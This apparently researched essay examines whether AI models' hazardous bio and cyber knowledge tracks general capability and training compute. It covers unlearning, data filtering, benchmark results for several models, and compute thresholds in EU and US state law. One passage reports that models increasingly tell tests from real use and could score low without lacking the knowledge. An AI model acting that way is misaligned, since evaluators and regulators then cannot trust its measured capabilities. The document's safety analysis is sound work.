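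Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on which trend it is compared with. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI considers it unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one. If they do, the two models may be in line with the new trend rather than ahead of it.

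### Was Mythos Preview ahead in general too?

An above-trend cyber score is evidence against the general factor only if the model was not equally far above the trend in everything else. If Anthropic simply trained a larger model than the trend predicted, for example, Mythos Preview should be ahead on both indices, and the link between hazard and capability would still hold.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Mythos is "not actually far off trend" on the general ECI. If he is right, nearly all of the 7 months is specific to cybersecurity. However, his evidence is a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, not a score that Epoch AI published. Epoch AI's documentation lists a Cyber-ECI but no general ECI for the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

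Anthropic's own figures suggest the opposite. It calculates a similar index from public and internal benchmarks, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so the gap is about 5 months of progress. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line.

Comparing the two leads requires a common unit. Epoch AI finds that the best general ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The Cyber-ECI rises at about the same pace, so 7 months corresponds to roughly 8 points and GPT-5.5's 3 months to roughly 3.5.

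| Reading of Mythos Preview's general position | General lead | Cyber lead | Lead specific to cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to trend (Marcus) | about 0 points | about 8 points | about 8 points |
| Ahead of trend (Anthropic's index) | about 6 points | about 8 points | about 2 points |

By Anthropic's figures, general progress accounts for most of the cyber lead. The remaining 2 points could easily be noise, since the interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to about 3.5 to 15 points. But the two leads come from different indices with different trend lines, one fitted only to Anthropic's models and the other to the models in Epoch AI's cyber data. Anthropic also chose the internal benchmarks in its index. These figures therefore can't settle whether Mythos Preview had a cyber gain that a general score would miss.

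### From a trend over time to a plot against capability

Unlike a trend line, which compares a model with others of the same date, the WMDP correlations compare it with others of similar general ability. Doing the same for cybersecurity would need a graph with general ECI on the horizontal axis and Cyber-ECI on the vertical. A model on the diagonal is as good at cyber tasks as its general ability predicts, and its height above the diagonal is its cyber surplus. On the figures above, Mythos Preview would be between 2 and 8 points above the diagonal. GPT-5.5 has a Cyber-ECI figure relative to its trend but no matching figure for general ECI, and the early Mythos checkpoint cannot be plotted at all.

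One or two points are too few to establish a correlation, but Epoch AI shows both indices for many models and releases the processed cyber results as a data file, so an evaluator could plot the full graph. The correlation would need careful interpretation, because the shared scaling and the joint first fit both link the two indices. The scatter around the diagonal would be more informative. Some of it would come from specialised models, which Epoch AI warns can have a low general ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

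A second graph, plotting the Cyber-ECI against the software engineering index, would help show whether any surplus comes from cyber skill specifically or from programming ability. Exploit writing is a kind of programming, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Anthropic's models have scored above their general ECI on software engineering in most generations. A Claude model could therefore stand above the diagonal in cyber only because it is a good programmer.

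According to The Decoder, AISI also favours a general explanation, seeing cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming rather than of explicit training for attacks. If so, a composite score with enough programming and multi-step tasks should predict cyber scores well, while one built mainly from exam questions might miss part of the gain. The 2024 capability score, which included no programming test, closely matched how models ranked on WMDP's cyber questions, but it might not do so on tests that require models to act.

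### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gave it the highest rating on its own cyber-risk scale. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reproduces OpenAI's benchmark scores, and the highest scores come from a version without the production safeguards. The model succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym tasks, compared with 30.3% for OpenAI's previous model (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

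These percentages understate how close the models are to the maximum. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow the full result the test requires, and Epoch AI uses 65% as the ceiling. By that estimate, Astra's 42.4% is about two thirds of what is achievable. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark that helped to reveal Mythos Preview's lead in the spring could no longer measure the best model by the autumn. A newer set of tasks, with material from June to August 2026, separated the models again, with Astra scoring 39.0% and the next best model 11.5%. The newer tasks may be harder, or models may have seen some of the older vulnerabilities during training.

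Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI took the Claude score on ExploitGym from Mythos, not from the product it is named for. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safety filters, so the score is a better measure of the model's skill but a worse guide to what a customer can do.

Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 12 points at writing exploits, but according to Futurum Group, OpenAI's own figures put Fable 5.1 ahead on three other benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a broad test of expert knowledge, and two programming tests. A few benchmarks that one company selected are weak evidence, and Astra may well be ahead on a full composite. Still, the two programming results are some evidence against the view that exploit skill simply follows programming skill, and a general score for each model would not by itself predict a 12-point gap in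 exploit writing.

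## Testing the cause by changing hazardous knowledge alone

Every correlation so far compares models that differ in many ways at once. A developer who builds a larger model usually also trains it on more text and better data, and its hazard scores and general scores both rise. Such comparisons can't show whether the two scores have to rise together. To find out, researchers have to change one and try to keep the other constant. Several teams have done this, either by altering finished models or by training new ones from scratch.

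### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities.

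Epoch AI finds examples of both in the history of the field. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next token of fairly ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI was not writing about weapons, but its distinction also applies to hazardous knowledge. If the deep explanation is right, a model that is good enough at biology, chemistry and programming will do well on hazard questions whatever its developer leaves out of the training data, because it can work out the answers. If the contingent explanation is right, models learn hazardous knowledge from particular texts, and this knowledge rises with general capability because developers train on ever more of the web and the scientific literature, which include those texts.

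Both explanations predict the same high correlation among ordinary models, but their predictions differ for a model that was not trained on the hazardous passages. If the deep explanation is right, the model's hazard score should stay close to that of its peers, or its general scores should fall too, whereas under the contingent explanation only the hazard score should fall.

### A second component in the benchmark data

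Epoch AI first looked for an answer in existing scores. It ran a principal component analysis, as Ren and colleagues had done with 12 benchmarks, on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. It included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. The most heavily weighted benchmarks all had weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so the component is close to a plain average.

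The first component's share in Epoch AI's data, about half, is lower than the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues found for chat models. Under the simplified formula relating this share to the average correlation between benchmarks, it corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5, compared with 0.675 in the earlier data. Epoch AI's benchmarks are also more varied, covering video understanding and computer use as well as exam questions. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This probably makes the first component look somewhat larger than it is, because the filled-in scores reflect each model's general level.

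To decide which other components were real, Epoch AI compared them with the components of randomly generated data of the same shape. Only the second component came close to standing out from the random ones, and Epoch AI calls it "borderline significant". It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to two vision tests and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

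Epoch AI thinks Anthropic concentrated on programming and other multi-step tasks, and that its models did not excel in mathematics because there was no similar effort there. This slightly favours the contingent explanation, though Epoch AI stresses that the evidence is not very strong. None of the benchmarks with large weights in either component tests hazardous knowledge, so the result concerns the general mix of skills. Epoch AI would prefer to find an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained for and see whether it correlates with the rest. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what models saw in training, but researchers who control the training do know.

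### Unlearning

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly as a target for unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses selected knowledge. Their own method, CUT, works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads a text. They first compare the activations for a prompt that presents the model as a novice in some hazardous subject with those for a prompt that presents it as an expert. The difference, h, is a direction that stands for ignorance of the subject. They then adjust the model's parameters to make this quantity small, on average over many texts:

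loss = ‖M(x₁) − (M₀(x₁) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(x₂) − M₀(x₂)‖²

Here M gives the activations of the altered model in one chosen layer, and M₀ gives those of the original. The text x₁ is hazardous and x₂ is ordinary. The first term is small only if the model's activations on hazardous text have moved towards ignorance, by an amount that c sets. The second is small only if its activations on ordinary text have barely changed, and α sets the weight of this term. In April 2024 the team replaced CUT with RMU, a simpler version that performs similarly according to the project notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

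Li and colleagues took hazardous biology text from the papers they had used to write the WMDP questions, and hazardous cybersecurity text from documents on GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, on the earlier version of WMDP. SCRUB, SSD and LLMU are other teams' unlearning methods.

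| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
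| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

CUT lowered both models' hazardous-knowledge scores to near the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model, Zephyr-7B, and 3.9 in the larger. Among the unaltered models in the same data, biology accuracy rises by about 6.5 points for every 10 points on MMLU. A model that scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU because it was slightly weaker overall should therefore score about one point lower in biology, but Zephyr-7B lost 36 points. As measured by the residual hazard score, CUT moved it from the trend line to far below it.

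By contrast, the older methods lowered MMLU scores more than biology scores. LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by 13 points and its biology score by only 6, and left the model almost useless in conversation. SSD lowered MMLU by 17 points and biology by 10. These failures are only weak evidence that hazardous and general knowledge are inseparable, because the methods may simply be crude. One success is much stronger evidence that they can be separated.

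Even CUT was imprecise. Zephyr-7B kept its accuracy on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the virology and computer security questions, which test introductory knowledge. Li and colleagues think the method didn't preserve knowledge precisely because it used Wikipedia as the ordinary text. The larger model also lost more general performance, though two models are too few to show a trend.

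Some evidence suggests that CUT removed more than the answers to the public questions. Accuracy fell on those questions and also on the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the altered models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

Pan and Wang are more sceptical of unlearning methods in general, which they say often suppress a behaviour and leave the underlying knowledge in place. Their own system, ICCU, doesn't change the model's parameters. It checks each query against written rules and refuses those that match. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, it refused 96% of WMDP's biology questions and only 3.3% of MMLU's. The hazard score of such a system is close to zero, even though the model inside it has lost no knowledge. Unlearning is therefore clear evidence that hazard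 scores can fall without a similar fall in general scores, but weaker evidence that hazardous knowledge can be removed without removing general knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering gives a cleaner test, because the model is never trained on the removed documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), AISI and the University of Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and settings, and all were trained on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion. Only the choice of documents differed. By the standard approximation, each run took 6 × (5.5 × 10¹¹) × (6.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a difference in hazard score between these models can't come from training compute.

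The filter drops documents that contain two or more terms from a list of about 6,000, which a language model drew from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. The "strong" version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The "weak" version was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to a small classifier that distinguished hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and it removed 5.0%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models trained on some documents more than once.

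The public page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives scores for 15 of the 18 models in the set. The first two columns show scores on the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, where guessing still gives 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology, 868 questions | WMDP biology, options removed | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
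| Lightest filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| "Weak" filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| "Strong" filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |

Because these models start not far above chance, a fair measure of the effect is the share of above-chance accuracy that they lose:

share lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 25)

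With the weak filter, the model loses 50% of its above-chance accuracy on the 868 questions, 84% when the answer options are removed, and under 1% on MMLU. With the strong filter, it does no better than guessing when the options are removed, and it loses 1.7 points on MMLU, or about 9% of its above-chance accuracy there.

The claim that filtering does not reduce general ability is slightly too strong. EleutherAI's page lists five models that went through both training phases with some filter and no other safeguard, and all five scored below the unfiltered model on MMLU, by about one point on average. Some of that loss may come from MMLU's biology and virology questions. By comparison, the five models lost an average of 7 points on the 868 hazard questions and 10 with the answer options removed. The 7-point gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter is probably an accident of training, since the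 unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell by 16 points during the final phase.

The experiment's main limitation is that its unfiltered model was weak. To save money, the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full biology test, and they acknowledge that it is not competitive with other open models of its size. Removing a modest amount of knowledge from a weak model is easier than removing a great deal from a strong one. Researchers have also sometimes restored knowledge that a developer had removed, more easily after unlearning than after filtering.

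Anthropic published a similar experiment, also in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one on ordinary data and the other on data without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the models they call medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They found no significant drop on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on programming and prose, but the mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear effect.

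The reported 33% reduction is the share lost, calculated with the formula above (2.9 points out of 8.7). It sounds larger than it is because the unfiltered model scored barely better than chance, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that small margin. The result supports separation, but the effect is modest.

The Anthropic team found it hard to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, which suffered first when they set the filter's threshold too strictly. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried, a large model working from written instructions did best on test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. They chose a small model that they had trained on labelled examples and that did almost as well. When they added the large model as a second check on documents the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the hazard score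 rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ from the artificial ones used to compare the classifiers. All three teams drew on WMDP's questions or source papers when they built or tested their methods, so part of each drop may be a fit to that public test.

Both filters remove whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens instead, so that a mostly harmless article would lose only its sensitive passages. For the same loss of other knowledge, token filtering removed more of the target knowledge than document filtering did. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, partly because tests such as WMDP require abilities that appear only in large models.

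*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports its largest effect in models with 1.8 billion parameters, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine. The filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, but it kept its ability in related fields. In a domain filtered this thoroughly, training compute is no longer a useful guide to what a model knows. The paper still calls filtering a "blunt instrument", because the classifier finds text related to a subject but can't pick out the text that makes a model more capable of harm.

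### Specialised models as a natural experiment

Some developers narrow their models' training for commercial reasons, which creates an accidental version of the same test. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, describes extra training on records of programs as they run, followed by practice in programming, mathematics and software engineering. If hazardous knowledge comes from particular texts, such a model should know less biology and chemistry than expected from its programming ability.

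It scored lowest of the four models Meta tested on both WMDP biology and WMDP chemistry. The table shows its lead or deficit against each of the others, in percentage points, on those subjects and on the cybersecurity questions.

| Code World Model compared with | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −8.2 | −8.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −8.3 | −11.9 | −6.9 |
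| Qwen3-Coder | −5.1 | −1.3 | −5.4 |

Code World Model scores clearly lower than gpt-oss-120b in the two sciences and no lower in the subject closest to programming, as the contingent explanation predicts. It scores lower than Llama 4 Maverick in all three subjects, as a generally weaker model would. Its chemistry score is nearly the same as that of Qwen3-Coder, another programming model. This could reflect a shared lack of chemistry in their training, or it could be chance, since the margin of error in chemistry is more than four points either way.

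Meta's safety report gives no score for Code World Model on a broad test such as MMLU, so it is hard to tell whether the model is weaker in general. Meta describes it as better at software engineering than open models of similar size and competitive with larger ones. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it solved 10, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, 10 for Qwen3-Coder and 7 for Llama 4 Maverick. But in biology it trailed gpt-oss-120b by about 15 points on the test of routine laboratory work and by about 17 on each of the two tests about viruses and other pathogens. The deficit therefore seems to cover biology as a whole rather than dangerous knowledge specifically.

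Size could also explain Code World Model's lower score. Among open models in the Shanghai data, WMDP biology scores closely followed parameter count, and Code World Model has about a quarter of the 120 billion parameters implied by gpt-oss-120b's name. The comparison is also not neutral because, as EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* points out, OpenAI reports having filtered the gpt-oss models' training data for safety, without describing how or how much it removed. Even so, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP biology, higher than Code World Model, which was built with no stated aim of limiting such knowledge.

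Meta has released versions of the model from three later stages of its training, all with the same number of parameters. An evaluator could run a better experiment by testing each version on WMDP and MMLU to see whether the science scores fall as the programming practice accumulates. The earliest public version already includes the training on running programs, so the experiment would miss any effect of that first step.

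### Stored facts and the ability to use them

The results from specialised models are mostly inconclusive, but the filtering and unlearning experiments rule out the strict form of the deep explanation, in which a single ability determines every score. If that were true, no choice of training documents could lower a model's biology hazard score to chance while keeping its MMLU score within two points of the original. Training on broad data links hazardous knowledge to general capability by default, but developers can weaken that link.

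These experiments have loosened the link with general capability only for some things, however. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 new multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, once with the abstract and once without. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than chance. With it, they came close to the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and apply them almost intact. That ability is general, and it presumably grows as models improve at everything else. The deep explanation may therefore still hold for reasoning, even though it is wrong about recall.

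Another experiment by the same team supports a similar conclusion. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and mixed the results into the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would lower the hazard score further. The score often rose instead, and correct facts can't have been the reason. The team suspects that biology-like text, true or false, made the models better at spotting plausible answers. If so, part of a hazard score reflects familiarity with the subject, and a developer can't remove that part without removing much of the model's knowledge of it.

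*Deep Ignorance* also offers a reason why filtering works for facts in particular. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models sometimes resisted misuse less well than unfiltered ones. Precise scientific knowledge, the paper argues, comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of it. A general tendency, such as willingness to write something abusive, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Practical skills probably lie somewhere between the two. These studies did not test whether filtering or unlearning made models worse at laboratory troubleshooting or writing exploits, where test scores depend most on reasoning and programming ability.

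It is also unknown whether filtering would work as well on more capable models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* score about 45% on MMLU, roughly half of what leading models achieve. A much stronger model might be able to reconstruct much of the filtered knowledge from permitted biology, which would raise its hazard score back towards the level its general ability predicts. The only measured trend suggests the opposite, since token-level filtering became more effective as models grew, but those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and the filtered knowledge was medical.

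## Deciding what follows for scaling and for safety claims

A developer that filters its training data can limit a model's hazardous knowledge as the model grows. Regulators can't count on every developer doing this, and several laws now use training compute to identify the models that need attention. Whether that is sensible depends on how reliably hazard rises with scale when developers don't intervene.

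### From compute to hazard

The argument that scaling makes models more useful to attackers assumes that more training compute makes a model more capable, that a more capable model answers more hazard questions correctly, and that a model that answers more of them is more useful to an attacker. Ren and colleagues measured the first two relationships among their base models and found a correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability and 0.925 between capability and accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Their data do not cover the third, which needs evidence of what people can do with a model's help.

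Two strong correlations usually imply a third, but only within limits. If r₁ is the correlation between compute and capability, and r₂ the one between capability and the hazard score, then the lowest possible correlation between compute and the hazard score is

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With a correlation of 0.965 between compute and capability (r₁) and 0.925 between capability and hazard scores (r₂), the correlation between compute and hazard scores in that sample had to be at least 0.79. This bound is approximate because the formula treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. If r₁ fell to 0.7 and r₂ stayed the same, the bound would drop to 0.38, so compute could be a poor guide to hazard even though capability was as good a guide as before.

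Ren and colleagues conclude that as models improve overall, "their potential for weaponization increases significantly". The Center for AI Safety wrote more cautiously in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that scaling "does not necessarily imply more safety". Nine of the paper's twelve authors list the Center as an affiliation. The Center is not neutral on compute rules, because the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, an earlier California bill aimed at models that cost over $100 million and took a very large amount of compute to train.

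### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). A provider can challenge this presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

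Three US states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's original RAISE Act also required a compute cost above $100 million, but an amendment replaced that definition with one that follows California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect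 on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws treats a model above the compute line as proven dangerous. In California, a developer above the line with annual revenue over $500 million must publish its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a new model. The laws therefore use compute to determine which developers must assess hazard, while the level of hazard has to be judged from other evidence.

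Compute suits that job because a developer knows it early. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to recitals in the AI Act saying that providers should know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, since training takes considerable planning. Similarly, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's law each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A benchmark score does poorly on the first criterion, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

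### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that first took C₀ FLOP takes this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If a model first reaches some capability at 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 3, another developer needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same result a year later, and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. After roughly two years and one month, the compute needed also falls below the EU's line.

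A threefold yearly gain is close to published estimates. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval was five to fourteen months, which means a tenfold reduction would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The estimate is based on tests of text prediction up to 2023, so it leaves out the gains from teaching models to reason.

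The invented models below show how this affects a fixed threshold. The third column gives the compute each model would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of year 0.

| Model | Training compute | Equivalent at year 0 | Above the EU line | Above the US state line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, year 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| Q, year 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | yes | no |
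| R, year 2 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | yes | no |
| S, year 3 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | no | no |

All four models are about equally capable, with Q, R and S slightly ahead of P. If hazard scores follow capability, all four contain about the same amount of knowledge that would help an attacker, but only P comes under all of these laws.

This effect is easy to miss in the 2024 correlations because the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested came out within about a year of each other, while their compute differed by factors of hundreds. A threefold gain in efficiency hardly changes the ranking of models so far apart. The models that regulators care about are much closer together in compute. Two years of progress at this rate would raise efficiency ninefold, almost the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds, so release date could matter as much as compute in ranking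 these models.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older, weaker GPT-4.5. It attributed this mainly to better returns from extra training after the initial run, and it expected later models to use more compute again. One reversal like this would barely change a correlation across dozens of models, but it is a serious error for a rule that has to sort the few leading ones.

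The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift across the industry. Gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, though larger initial runs still help. One of these techniques is to let a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but excludes computing at the time of use. That omission matters for hazard tests that involve reasoning, because switching on a thinking mode added 10 to 23 points on ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures, with no extra training.

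Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The smaller model can approach the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended law's definition draws on California's, which has no such clause.

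Open-weight models make these gaps more important, because a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about three months on average. At threefold yearly progress, an open developer three months behind will usually need about three quarters as much compute as the leader, and one a year behind will need a third as much. If the leader's model took just over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the open model a year behind would be above the EU's threshold and well below the American one.

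### The frontier or a fixed level of danger

Algorithmic progress also means that a threshold meant to cover every model that could do a given amount of harm has to fall over time, threefold a year in the example above. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day has to rise instead, because leading developers generally spend more on each generation.

The existing laws mix two aims, capturing the most advanced models and capturing models above a fixed level of danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the 10²⁵ threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, and expects the models in the class to change over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Cheaper hardware lets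 everyone train larger models, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to capture only the frontier, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to capture a fixed level of danger.

California's annual review is meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", but the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may need further legislation.

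Weapons knowledge is mostly a fixed danger. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen does not become harmless when a better model comes out, although defences may improve in the meantime. A compute threshold aimed at this danger would have to fall so fast that it would soon cover many ordinary models. After four years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even if the threshold is not lowered, it will cover many more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

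### Choosing a trigger

A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would correct for most of this. It would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 and place the four invented models side by side, whatever their compute. But a model's score is available only after training, and it misses hazards that develop faster than general ability, as may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. An index can also overstate hazard, because it can't distinguish a model whose developer filtered out weapons knowledge from one whose developer didn't.

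A hazard test is closest to the actual concern, and some companies already act on such tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. As a legal trigger, though, a hazard test has several weaknesses:

- Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and once the best models bunch near the top, a pass mark no longer separates them.
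- Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a capable model could score low without lacking the knowledge.
- California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Li and colleagues drew many of WMDP's biology questions from open-access papers, so a high WMDP score would be weak evidence of risk as that law defines it.

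Compute is the best of the three for deciding who must run tests, because it alone is known in advance and outsiders have some chance of checking it. It is the worst for judging whether a model is dangerous. A workable rule would require testing above a compute threshold, use a capability index to bring in efficient models below it, and base safeguards on hazard tests harder than WMDP. The AI Act already has room for most of this, since Article 51 allows a model below 10²⁵ FLOP to be brought in through benchmarks or a Commission decision. California's law has no equivalent beyond the yearly review. A federal executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme avoids the problem for now. According to Crowell & Moring, it gives no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

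So "hazard rises with scale by default" is a reasonable planning assumption for models of the same period and type. It is much less reliable as a claim about a particular amount of compute, because the compute associated with a given hazard score changes every year.

### Whether the tests measure safety

Ren and colleagues judge that weaponization benchmarks are generally "not prone to safetywashing". Scaling up a model lowers its inverted WMDP score, and a developer can raise that score only by suppressing hazardous knowledge or making the model weaker. Scores on half of the other safety benchmarks they examined rise with scale instead. On TruthfulQA, for example, a developer can report progress on truthfulness just by training a larger model.

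The strongest objection to relying on WMDP comes from the same paper. Ren and colleagues call GPQA and QuALITY, two tests that researchers use in work on supervising advanced AI, a "construct redundancy" because they add little to a measurement of general capability. If QuALITY is redundant because it has an 88.8% correlation with the capability score, it is hard to see why WMDP, at 88.6%, is not. Ren and colleagues also warn against the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

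The two judgements concern different uses of a benchmark. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as both a competition that draws effort towards a higher score and a source of diagnostic information that can guide policy. WMDP is useful as a competition because its negative correlation with general capability means it rewards the right work. It is less useful for diagnosing an ordinary model, because it mostly repeats information already in the capability score.

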